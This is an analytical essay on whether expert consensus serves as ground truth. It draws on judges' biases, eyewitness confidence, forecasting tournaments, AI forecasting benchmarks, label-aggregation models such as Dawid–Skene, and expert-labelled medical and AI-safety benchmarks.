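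Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward whatever number is at hand. The judges read about a man who was left in a wheelchair after a delivery truck hit him, and they decided how much compensation to award. Some first had to rule on a meritless motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it did not meet the court's $75,000 minimum, and all but two of them rejected it. Guthrie (2007), in *Misjudging*, reports that the judges who had ruled on the motion awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not.

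In a later experiment, a high number also raised judges' awards. Judges who learned that a plaintiff's lawyer had demanded $10 million in settlement talks awarded $2,210,000 on average, compared with $808,000 from judges who heard only that he wanted a lot of money. The medians were closer, at $1 million and $700,000, so a few very large awards account for much of the difference in averages. Laypeople respond in the same way. In one study, mock jurors awarded about $90,000 when the lawyer asked for $100,000, and nearly $300,000 when the lawyer asked for $500,000 in the same case.

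Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know that it happened. The judges read about a prisoner whom a trial court had penalised for bringing a baseless lawsuit. Guthrie and his co-authors told each judge that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, cancelled it or ordered a lighter one, and asked which result had been most likely. Of the judges told that the penalty was upheld, 81.5% picked upholding it as the most likely result, compared with 27.8% of those told that it was cancelled and 40.4% of those told that the court ordered a lighter one. Guthrie notes, however, that Kip Viscusi saw little hindsight bias among judges at a law and economics conference.

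The third illusion is egocentric bias. When judges ranked themselves against the others in the room by how often higher courts had overturned their decisions, 87.7% placed themselves in the half overturned less often.

The fourth, the inverse fallacy, is close to the error that clinicians made on the 1-in-1,000 question. A barrel falls from a warehouse hoist and injures a passer-by. Workers secure 1 barrel in 1,000 negligently. A negligently secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time, and a safely secured one 1% of the time. Of every 100,000 barrels, 100 are negligently secured and 90 of those fall, while 999 of the other 99,900 fall. The probability that negligence caused the accident is therefore 90 in 1,089, or 8.3%.

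*Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) reports that about 40% of the judges chose the right range, 0–25%, and about 40% chose 76–100%. It compares this result favourably with the 1978 study, in which fewer than 20% of doctors answered the 1-in-1,000 question correctly. The comparison is too generous to the judges, who chose from four ranges and would have scored 25% by guessing, whereas the doctors had to supply a figure.

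The last illusion, framing, arises because people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (2018) explains that lawsuits bring this out because a plaintiff weighs a certain payment against the chance of a larger one, while a defendant weighs a certain loss against the chance of losing nothing. Gilliland and Dunn (2008), in *Decision making in civil disputes*, describe an experiment in which Rachlinski offered people a $30,000 settlement or a trial with a 30% chance of a $100,000 award. The two options have the same expected value. Of the participants in the plaintiff's position, 82% settled, compared with 45% of those in the defendant's.

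*Judging by Heuristic* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2002) reports that the magistrates were less susceptible than other people to framing and the inverse fallacy, but just as susceptible to anchoring, hindsight bias and egocentric bias. Much of this comparison relies on earlier studies that used different problems. Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos, whose study Guthrie also describes, compared judges and jurors more directly by giving both groups in Ohio the same case about an exploding petrol can. None of the judges who saw only the basic facts found the manufacturer liable, compared with 25% of those who also learned of a recall letter and that a court had ruled it inadmissible. The figures for jurors were 8.8% and 27.3%. In other experiments, however, illegally obtained evidence of a defendant's guilt did not sway judges, so they can sometimes disregard what they should not have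 heard.

The judges answered short written problems at conferences, with nothing at stake. They might take more care in court, but they would also hear more numbers and more inadmissible evidence.

These experiments get round a difficulty that besets the surveys of beliefs. Nobody knows the correct compensation for losing the use of one's legs, and the anchoring experiment does not require anyone to know it. Suppose the true figure is t. Judges who never saw the $75,000 figure award t + b₁ on average, and judges who saw it award t + b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are the leans that each group shares. Chance decided which judges went into which group, so the difference between the two averages estimates

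(t + b₂) − (t + b₁) = b₂ − b₁,

and t drops out. Here the difference is −$367,000. Agreement statistics could not have revealed it. But the experiment only measures the effect of the detail that the experimenter varied. It gives no estimate of b₁, the lean that judges bring with them, and it cannot tell anyone what the award should have been.

### How much a witness's confidence is worth

The memory surveys have no such device and depend on an answer key. Melinder and Magnussen took their correct answers from surveys of experts, research reviews and meta-analyses, and conceded that memory science "does not have a metric gold standard", as Jarrett reports. In these surveys, then, professionals are wrong about memory when they disagree with memory researchers. That is usually a reasonable standard, but the researchers changed their minds on one question of great importance to courts.

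Jurors tend to believe confident witnesses. For years, researchers and expert witnesses told courts that this was a mistake. In 2005, Georgia's Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty. An official report behind New Jersey's jury instructions asserted in 2011 that "the experts unanimously agree, that confidence is not closely correlated to accuracy". In a 2014 brief, the American Psychological Association described the relationship between confidence and accuracy as weak.

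Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, collected these statements and argued that they were too sweeping. Wells was one of the researchers who had pressed for better lineups. After reanalysing the evidence, they concluded that under "pristine" conditions confidence is a strong guide to accuracy, and witnesses who are highly confident about a suspect are usually right. For conditions to be pristine, the witness must be identifying the suspect for the first time, and the lineup must contain only one suspect among "fillers", people known to be innocent who resemble the suspect. The officer running the lineup must not influence the choice, and the witness must state their confidence at once.

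Part of the earlier pessimism about eyewitness confidence came from bad procedures. Police used to show witnesses lineups made up entirely of suspects, so any choice would incriminate somebody, and then tell hesitant witnesses that they had chosen well. By the trial, these witnesses were certain. Researchers were right to warn courts about that certainty, but many of their warnings did not distinguish it from the confidence witnesses had expressed at the first lineup.

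The choice of statistic can also make confidence look less useful than it is. The 2014 brief quoted average correlations between "little more than 0 and .29". Imagine that a third of witnesses say they are 70% sure, a third 80% and a third 90%, and that each group is right exactly as often as it claims. These witnesses are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often they are right, and a jury could take their figures at face value. For such witnesses, the correlation between confidence and accuracy equals the standard deviation of confidence divided by that of accuracy, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

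0.082 / 0.40 ≈ 0.20.

That correlation falls within the range the brief presented as weak. It is low because these witnesses differ little in confidence and because even an 80% chance of being correct leaves many individual errors.

The evidence for the revised view comes from staged crimes, where researchers know who did it, and from real police lineups. In a real lineup nobody can be sure the suspect is guilty, but a witness who picks a filler has certainly made a mistake. UC San Diego's *Confidence Counts* describes one study of real lineups, whose results contradicted earlier laboratory work that had questioned the link between confidence and accuracy. Wixted and Wells do not extend their conclusion to jurisdictions that still run poor lineups. An unfair lineup can make even a highly confident identification unreliable.

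So experts were partly wrong to correct jurors who trusted confident witnesses. Advice to courts has changed accordingly. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) describe an older recommendation that expert testimony should stress how far confidence is from a perfect indicator of accuracy. They contrast it with newer advice that jurors should consider how certain a witness was at the first identification and disregard how certain the witness is at trial.

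This does not invalidate the judges' and psychologists' low scores, since the tests covered many other topics. Wise and colleagues also faulted judges for not knowing that confidence *at trial* is a weak indicator of accuracy, and Wixted and Wells agree. But the reversal does make some of the scores harder to interpret. In a survey of American lawyers, defence attorneys averaged 78% on questions about eyewitnesses and prosecutors 47%. Wise and colleagues attribute the gap partly to defence attorneys being more sceptical of witnesses rather than more knowledgeable. If most of the correct answers on a test are reasons to doubt witnesses, a lawyer who doubts every witness will do well, including on any question where the researchers were themselves too sceptical.

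Too much doubt about eyewitnesses' confidence can hurt innocent defendants as well as help guilty ones. In 1985 Jennifer Thompson confidently told a North Carolina jury that Ronald Cotton had raped her. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. When she first saw his photograph in a police lineup, she had hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy". Officers encouraged her, and her certainty grew. Wixted and Wells argue that the legal system's mistake was to ignore that first hesitation. A jury would also ignore it if a judge told them to disregard confidence altogether.

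## How well experts forecast, compared with the public and simple rules

In the surveys about memory, researchers wrote the answer key and later changed part of it. Forecasting mostly avoids that problem, which makes it the cleanest test of whether experts know better than other people. A forecaster states a probability before anyone knows the answer, and researchers then compare it with what happens. People still have to choose the questions and decide whether the event took place as described, but the result of an election or an interest-rate decision rarely leaves much to argue about.

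### The Brier score

Researchers often grade probabilities with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(f − o)²,

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

On the day before the 2026 elections to the US Senate, a group of superforecasters (people with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning in Iowa. Prices on the betting market Polymarket implied 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters' squared error was (0.52 − 1)² = 0.230 and the market's was (0.43 − 1)² = 0.325. If he had lost, the errors would have been 0.270 and 0.185, and the market's forecast would have been more accurate.

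One race is therefore very weak evidence of skill, which has to be measured by an average over many questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives averages of 0.086 and 0.101 over 16 races, counting a still undecided race in Alaska as a Democratic win. Sixteen races is still a small sample, and Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

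The score rewards honesty. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster states f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is zero only when f equals p, so both exaggerating and hedging make the expected score worse. A doctor who says "50%" to mean "likely enough to treat" would score worse for it under this rule.

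### Political experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large test of political experts and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Collins writes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that, over almost 20 years, participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election.

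Tetlock scored experts' forecasts on calibration and discrimination. Discrimination means giving high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what didn't. He compared the experts with an imaginary "chimp" that gives each of three possible outcomes a one-in-three chance. Exactly one of the three always happens, so the chimp's forecasts come true a third of the time. That makes it perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination. The experts, who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field, barely beat it.

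Undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than the experts, a result that Collins thinks most accounts of the book leave out. But the experts did about as well outside their own field as inside it. CXO Advisory, an investment-research site, calls the people forecasting outside their field "dilettantes" in its summary and says that specialists overestimated the chances of rare events more than dilettantes did. It seems that a general education in politics improved forecasts and further specialisation didn't, though it did make people more confident.

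Simple rules that projected the recent past into the future beat the experts, and more elaborate statistical models beat them by a wide margin. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had made the test too hard because all three outcomes were plausible, so experts got no credit for ruling out absurd ones, such as an economy growing by a million per cent. This is a reasonable defence when experts are compared with random guessing, but it doesn't help much when they are compared with the statistical rules, which were tested on the same questions.

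Tetlock also divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain everything through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes were more accurate individually, but the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and it beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. The hedgehogs held different big ideas, so many of their errors cancelled out. If they had all held the same idea, averaging would have improved their accuracy far less.

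### Social scientists and the public

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) compared experts, laypeople and simple rules on the same task. In spring 2020, 86 teams of social scientists and 802 members of the American public received past data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and forecast the next 12 months.

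The scientists were significantly more accurate than the public on four of the 12 measures and no better on the other eight. On half of the measures, the two groups' average predicted paths overlapped, and those predictions mostly missed what happened, except for life satisfaction. On 11 of the 12, at least one of three simple statistical methods did about as well as the scientists or better.

Experts and laypeople may have made the same wrong prediction because they extended the same trend, not because they shared a misconception. Both groups had just seen the same data, and the pandemic had only begun. Some evidence also favours the experts. Teams with expertise in the particular subject did better, unlike Tetlock's specialists. In a second tournament six months later, which added newer data, scientists beat the average of the simple methods on seven measures.

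### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Experts beat the public much more clearly in a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts made between June and October 2022 by 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

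The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts answering questions in their own field scored almost the same as superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

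Individual forecasters still failed to beat either a "no change" rule or a rule that extends the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and such rules do very well on these until something changes. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

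The results were different for AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models, and the fourth covers AI systems' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
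| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were closer than the superforecasters on all four results, but still gave each one less than a 50% chance. If each row is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the experts' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. This selection is harsh on both groups, because the institute highlighted these results as surprises. The four errors are also related, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would probably have missed all four in the same direction.

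Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from optimism about technology rather than from knowing more about AI.

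Experts were far more accurate than the public but still erred in the same direction as the other skilled group. Comparing their scores with the public's could not have revealed this error, because scores measure the size of forecasting errors, not their direction. A developer who graded an AI system in 2022 by how closely it matched the experts would have penalised it for giving the Olympiad result even odds.

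More recent forecasts suggest that the public also underestimates AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came somewhat closer. On a test of competitive programming, Todd had predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters or the public. AI systems reached 53% a year early. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

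Heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, so not everyone erred in the same direction. Most people choosing a neutral panel would probably have excluded them because they have products to sell.

### Accuracy now and beliefs about 2100

The tournament's organisers also wanted to know whose views on long-run dangers to trust. The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that both groups changed their views little over four months of discussion, in which they had incentives to share their best arguments.

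Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about any of the long-run risks, so giving more weight to those with the best record so far did not settle which beliefs to trust. Skill at predicting the next three years may be a poor guide to skill at predicting catastrophes by 2100, or 38 questions may be too few to separate skill from luck.

More questions will be resolved in 2030, but at least one will depend on expert opinion. That question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. There is no agreed way to measure whether a system qualifies, so even a tournament built around outcomes had to rely on an expert's judgment.

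### AI forecasters

ForecastBench, also run by the institute, tests AI systems only on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. For its first comparison with humans, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts on 200 questions from 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096 and the public's 0.121. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

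Part of each score measured agreement with the crowd instead of accuracy. Half of the overall score came from questions on prediction markets and forecasting sites. If a question had no answer yet, the researchers compared each forecast with the site's current crowd forecast, reasoning that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the deadline approaches. Until the answer is known, a forecaster who rightly disagrees with the crowd loses points.

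AI systems had overtaken the median public forecaster by October 2025. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the best system, from the company Cassi AI, a test of the hypothesis of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41.

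The main objection is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. To make scores comparable, the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 questions with known answers and the market scored 0.1003, giving the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score was slightly better, at −0.0220. Dominus also found that, after correcting for the number of entries tested, none of the 527 entries demonstrably beat the market price that forecasters had been able to see.

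Good Judgment complains in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares improving machines with an old snapshot of people "working largely alone, with minimal updating". The complaint about age is fair, but the one about working alone is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see and discuss one another's forecasts for roughly the second half of the nine-day exercise. Good Judgment also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. But the superforecasters saw market prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

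The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. More recent data come from a live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. In the summer 2026 contest, four of the ten professionals still finished above every AI system.

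Metaculus researchers have also tuned the instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to bring its answers closer to the crowd's forecasts, as described in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the site's research. The new instructions did better than the old ones when judged against the crowd, but worse when judged against actual outcomes on about 350 live questions, earning 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71 for the old ones. The researchers list several possible reasons but have tested none of them.

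## The view that expert agreement is the best available ground truth

Few developers who rely on experts think experts are infallible. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) quotes the makers of a tool that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, who say they look for "the best available ground truth via a panel of medical sub-specialist experts". On this view, developers should use a panel's answer until somebody offers a better one, and for many questions no better answer is available.

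### The case for consensus

Many expert judgments have no later outcome to check them against. Radiologists estimate a child's bone age by matching an X-ray of the hand to pictures in an atlas, and no further test reveals the correct figure. Tracing the exact edge of a brain tumour on an MRI scan is a similar judgment. A biopsy or long-term records can confirm a breast cancer diagnosis, but such evidence is expensive and slow to obtain. One radiologist told Lebovitz and colleagues that it takes at least a year to find out whether a negative result was wrong. A developer who accepted only outcomes as ground truth would have to abandon AI tools for some of these tasks and delay others.

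Experts also usually know more than the people who might replace them. Specialists in the existential-risk tournament forecast far better than educated members of the public, and Tetlock's political experts easily beat undergraduates. Even at estimating the probability of disease, which clinicians do badly, doctors were more accurate than patients in the experiment that compared them. This is a good reason to start from the experts' answer, though it doesn't guarantee that they are right on a particular question.

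Asking several experts helps further, because their slips tend to cancel. If five experts each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84.

With 11 such experts, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

Training a system on many labels has a similar effect, so a system can end up better than the people who taught it. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) showed this with handwritten digits whose true values were known. A small neural network trained on correct labels misread 1.01% of new digits. When half of the training labels were replaced with randomly chosen wrong digits, the error rate rose only to 2.29%, and with 80% of the labels wrong it was 8.23%. The network could still learn because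 the wrong labels were scattered, so that even at 80% the right digit appeared 20% of the time and each of the nine wrong ones only about 9%. The paper says the result holds "provided the teacher's errors are random". If the teacher had called every 4 a 9, the network would have learned to do the same.

Finally, people can inspect and challenge a consensus, because a panel can record who took part, what evidence they read and where they disagreed. Experts sometimes correct themselves this way, as memory researchers did when they changed their advice about confident witnesses. Professional agreement also has some legal weight. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, radiologists sued over a missed diagnosis defend themselves by showing that they followed their profession's best practices.

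### How panels turn opinions into labels

The simplest method is to have experts label each case separately and then combine their answers. The developers of the bone-age tool averaged the estimates of three paediatric radiologists. When the answers are categories, developers often take a majority vote. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes this for a test in which a model must pick the better of two items, and the correct answer is the item most expert raters chose.

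Other methods give senior people more say. For the brain-tumour tool, one of four experts outlined each tumour, and a certified neuroradiologist revised and approved the outline. Guan and colleagues' main project graded photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Pairs of doctors using a five-grade scale agreed only 55.4% of the time, and doctors who later regraded a photograph gave it the same grade only 70.7% of the time. For the test images, three retinal specialists therefore discussed their disagreements until they settled on one grade.

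When experts discuss a case, they can correct a colleague's misreading instead of just outvoting it. But their final opinions are no longer independent, and a persuasive expert can lead the others into the same mistake. Voting and discussion also both hide how close a case was. Gitau objects that a majority vote turns a borderline cell into a definite one, and favours "soft" labels that record the spread of opinion, such as 60% for one type of cell and 40% for another.

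A more elaborate method is the Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979. It deals with the problem that some labellers are better than others, but nobody knows which ones without knowing the right answers. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe it as estimating the hidden true labels and each labeller's reliability together. A common way to run it goes as follows:

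1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each labeller's answers with these guesses to estimate how often that labeller gives each answer when the truth is, say, "cancer" or "no cancer".
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible truth, giving more weight to labellers who seem reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

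The third step uses Bayes' rule. If labellers 1, 2 and so on give the labels y₁, y₂, …, then

P(truth is k | labels) ∝ p(k) × π₁(y₁ | k) × π₂(y₂ | k) × …,

where p(k) is how common answer k is, and πᵢ(y | k) is the chance that labeller i answers y when the truth is k. Somebody who writes "cancer" on every scan has no influence, because that label is equally likely whatever the truth. Somebody who reliably mixes up two categories can still be useful, because the model learns to reverse the mistake.

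Multiplying the probabilities together is only valid if labellers err independently once the true answer is fixed. A shared misconception breaks that assumption.

### What happens when the experts share an error

Suppose five experts answer 100 yes-or-no questions. On 80 of them, each expert is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On the other 20, which involve a false belief common in the profession, each expert is right only 10% of the time. Each expert still gets 70% right on average, as in the earlier calculation.

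| | 80 ordinary questions | 20 affected questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert is right | 85% | 10% | 70% |
| Majority of five is right | 97% | 1% | 78% |
| Two experts agree | 74.5% | 82% | 76% |
| All five agree | 44% | 59% | 47% |

The majority gets 78% right instead of 84%. As the panel grows, its majority gets closer to answering all 80 ordinary questions correctly and all 20 affected ones incorrectly, so adding experts cannot raise its accuracy above 80%.

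Agreement statistics do not reveal the shared false belief, because the experts agree more often on the questions they get wrong than on those they get right. They also agree more overall than a panel without the false belief would, so someone choosing between the two panels by agreement would pick the worse one. Two independent experts who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of questions, while two members of this panel agree on 76%.

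Cleaning the dataset by keeping only the questions on which all the experts agree makes its answers slightly less accurate. The panel is unanimous on about 47 questions, and about 12 of those answers are wrong, so the cleaned set is about 75% correct. If five experts with the same average accuracy made errors independently, almost 99% of their unanimous answers would be correct. Soft labels wouldn't help much either, because they would assign about 90% probability to the wrong answer on each question affected by a shared misconception.

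The Dawid–Skene model fails in the same way. It infers the hidden answers that best explain the experts' agreement, and on the affected questions those are the answers the false belief produces. Each expert gives the group's favoured answer about 86% of the time, so the model would estimate that each is about 86% accurate, when the real figure is 70%. Suppose a sixth expert does not hold the false belief and has an 85% chance of being right on every question. She would give the favoured answer on only about 71% of the questions, so the model would rate her as the least reliable of the six.

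Later models also estimate how difficult each question is. That would not rescue the panel, because the experts agree most on the affected questions, which would therefore look easy. Chew and colleagues' own framework shows why labels alone can't solve the problem. They write each label as

true value + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ,

where βⱼ is error that comes from the item, ρᵢ is the labeller's own tendency, and σᵢⱼₜ is momentary error such as a lapse of attention. More labellers and repeated labels help separate the last two terms from the rest. But if everyone makes the same error on an item, the true value and βⱼ always appear as a sum, and somebody who has only the labels cannot tell how much of it is error.

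A faulty answer key also distorts comparisons between people and machines. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* that such comparisons typically ignore uncertainty in the experts' answers. In the example, a system that knew every true answer would score 78% against the panel's majority, while another expert with the panel's knowledge and its false belief would score about 84%. The perfect system would therefore appear to fall short of human performance.

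The numbers are invented, and most fields probably have a smaller share of affected questions. But some real questions are like the 20, such as the one about a positive mammogram, which most practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' study got wrong in the same direction.

### Expert labels for medical images

Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months in 2019 watching radiologists with management roles at a large American hospital decide whether to adopt five AI tools. All five had impressive scores. The makers of the bone-age tool, for example, reported 0.989 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the labels. But none of the tools met expectations when the hospital tried them on its own cases. One radiologist complained that the tumour tool's outline included "half the scalp".

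The managers had first asked how well qualified the labellers were, but after the trials they began to ask how reliable a radiologist's label was. "Is the radiologist right?" one said. "We don't know!" Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that labels capture experts' "know-what", their final answers, but not the "know-how" with which experts handle uncertainty. In the study behind the mammography tool, for instance, the radiologists deliberately did not look at patients' earlier images, so that they and the software would work from the same information. In ordinary practice, radiologists consider it malpractice to skip those images.

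Bad labels plausibly explain some of the disappointment, but the trials could not separate them from other causes. The hospital judged the tools mainly against its own radiologists, who may have followed different standards from the original labellers or made mistakes. For the two breast-cancer tools, the hospital's test was arguably weaker than the makers'. The hospital used a single radiologist's reading for most cases, while the makers had used biopsy results or, for some patients in the ultrasound study, a diagnosis after a year's follow-up. One manager said the mammography tool was wrong in many cases and the radiologist was wrong in many others.

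The hospital went ahead with three of the tools anyway. The managers thought so little of their existing method for measuring brain tumours that almost any tool seemed an improvement, and they hoped to learn more about estimating bone age. The chest X-ray tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the images, so its mistakes would do less harm. These are sensible reasons for using a tool of uncertain accuracy, and none requires the labels to be right.

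Expert labels at first look much worse in public datasets of chest X-rays. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two certified radiologists reviewed 120 images from each of two widely used collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They accepted 52% and 59% of the labels in MIMIC-CXR, and 49% and 50% in CheXpert. For MIMIC-CXR images labelled as lung cancer, they accepted only 15% and 30%.

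But a program had assigned those labels by extracting them from radiologists' ordinary reports. It handled negation badly. For example, it produced the label "pneumonia" from a report that found nothing "to suggest pneumonia". Rafferty and Rajan checked the reports for the 70 disputed CheXpert images, and 64 of the reports supported the reviewers. The sample also probably exaggerates the problem in MIMIC-CXR, because it contained equal numbers of images for each of six labels. In MIMIC-CXR itself, normal images are the most common, and the reviewers accepted 80–85% of the "normal" labels.

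The audit is therefore mostly evidence against careless use of experts' reports, and weaker evidence about whether the experts were right. The two reviewers disagreed on about a fifth of the labels, usually because one accepted the disease on the label and the other saw nothing wrong or couldn't make out the disease. Where both agreed with the original report, all three radiologists had similar training and had looked at the same image, so the check would have missed any error common to radiologists.

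### Expert-written benchmarks

The wrong answers that auditors found in Humanity's Last Exam don't weaken the case for consensus much. Each answer began as one contributor's work, and auditors could rework the problems to show that some answers were wrong. Such errors are a reason to have more experts check each answer, as defenders of consensus recommend.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, adds more checks. For its strictest subset, GPQA Diamond, they looked for questions where other experts chose the writer's answer and most skilled non-experts did not. This catches many one-off mistakes, but it also tends to remove questions on which experts and laypeople share a misconception. If the writer's answer is true, the expert checkers will choose a different one, and if it repeats the misconception, the non-experts will choose it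 too and the question will look too easy. A high score on such a test is therefore very weak evidence about whether a model has picked up these shared misconceptions.

HealthBench has no such filter, because it tests advice that ordinary people might ask for. Disagreements among the physicians who mark the answers can expose a badly worded criterion, but a false belief that nearly all physicians hold would go unnoticed both when the criteria are written and when the answers are marked.

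### When only opinion is available

Benchmarks in science and medicine could in principle use proofs, experiments or patient records instead of expert agreement. The TASTE benchmark of AI safety proposals, which Baig and colleagues published in August 2026, has no such alternative because much AI safety research concerns the risks of systems that do not exist yet.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them read each set of three. The correct answer for a pair of proposals is the preference of a single researcher who felt strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a partner and whose scores for the two differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues then checked that preference against the scores of researchers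 who had not taken part in the same discussion, which produced the 77% estimate of agreement. They report 83% on the 50 of the 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

Discussion alone did not produce this agreement. Across all confidence levels, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 53% before it and 49% after. Agreement rose only for strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%, but those figures are based on just 76 and 65 comparisons, so the increase could be partly due to chance. It rose further, to 77%, after Baig and colleagues also required a clear gap in scores and limited how often any one proposal could appear.

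The researchers also had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A commenter on the version that Baig and colleagues posted to the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

More time would reduce misreadings, but not necessarily shared bias. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme or one research centre, and they may well have similar ideas about which projects are promising. Baig and colleagues justified their filters partly by showing that the filters increased agreement. That makes sense if most errors are random, but if the researchers also share some mistaken preferences, the filters could favour pairs on which they all make the same mistake, as unanimity did in the worked example.

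It is hard to say how much of the gap between the best model's 60% and the researchers' 77% reflects poor judgment. The instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models often did so anyway. They failed to apply the researchers' standard, whether or not that standard is a good one. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. This is better evidence of unreliable judgment, because the order should not matter whichever proposal is better.

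Baig and colleagues make a fairly modest claim for the benchmark, calling it a proxy and saying that a model that predicts experienced researchers' judgments well could stand in for their feedback. Agreement is the right thing to measure for that purpose, but it is a weaker guide if developers use the score to decide whether a model can choose research directions by itself.

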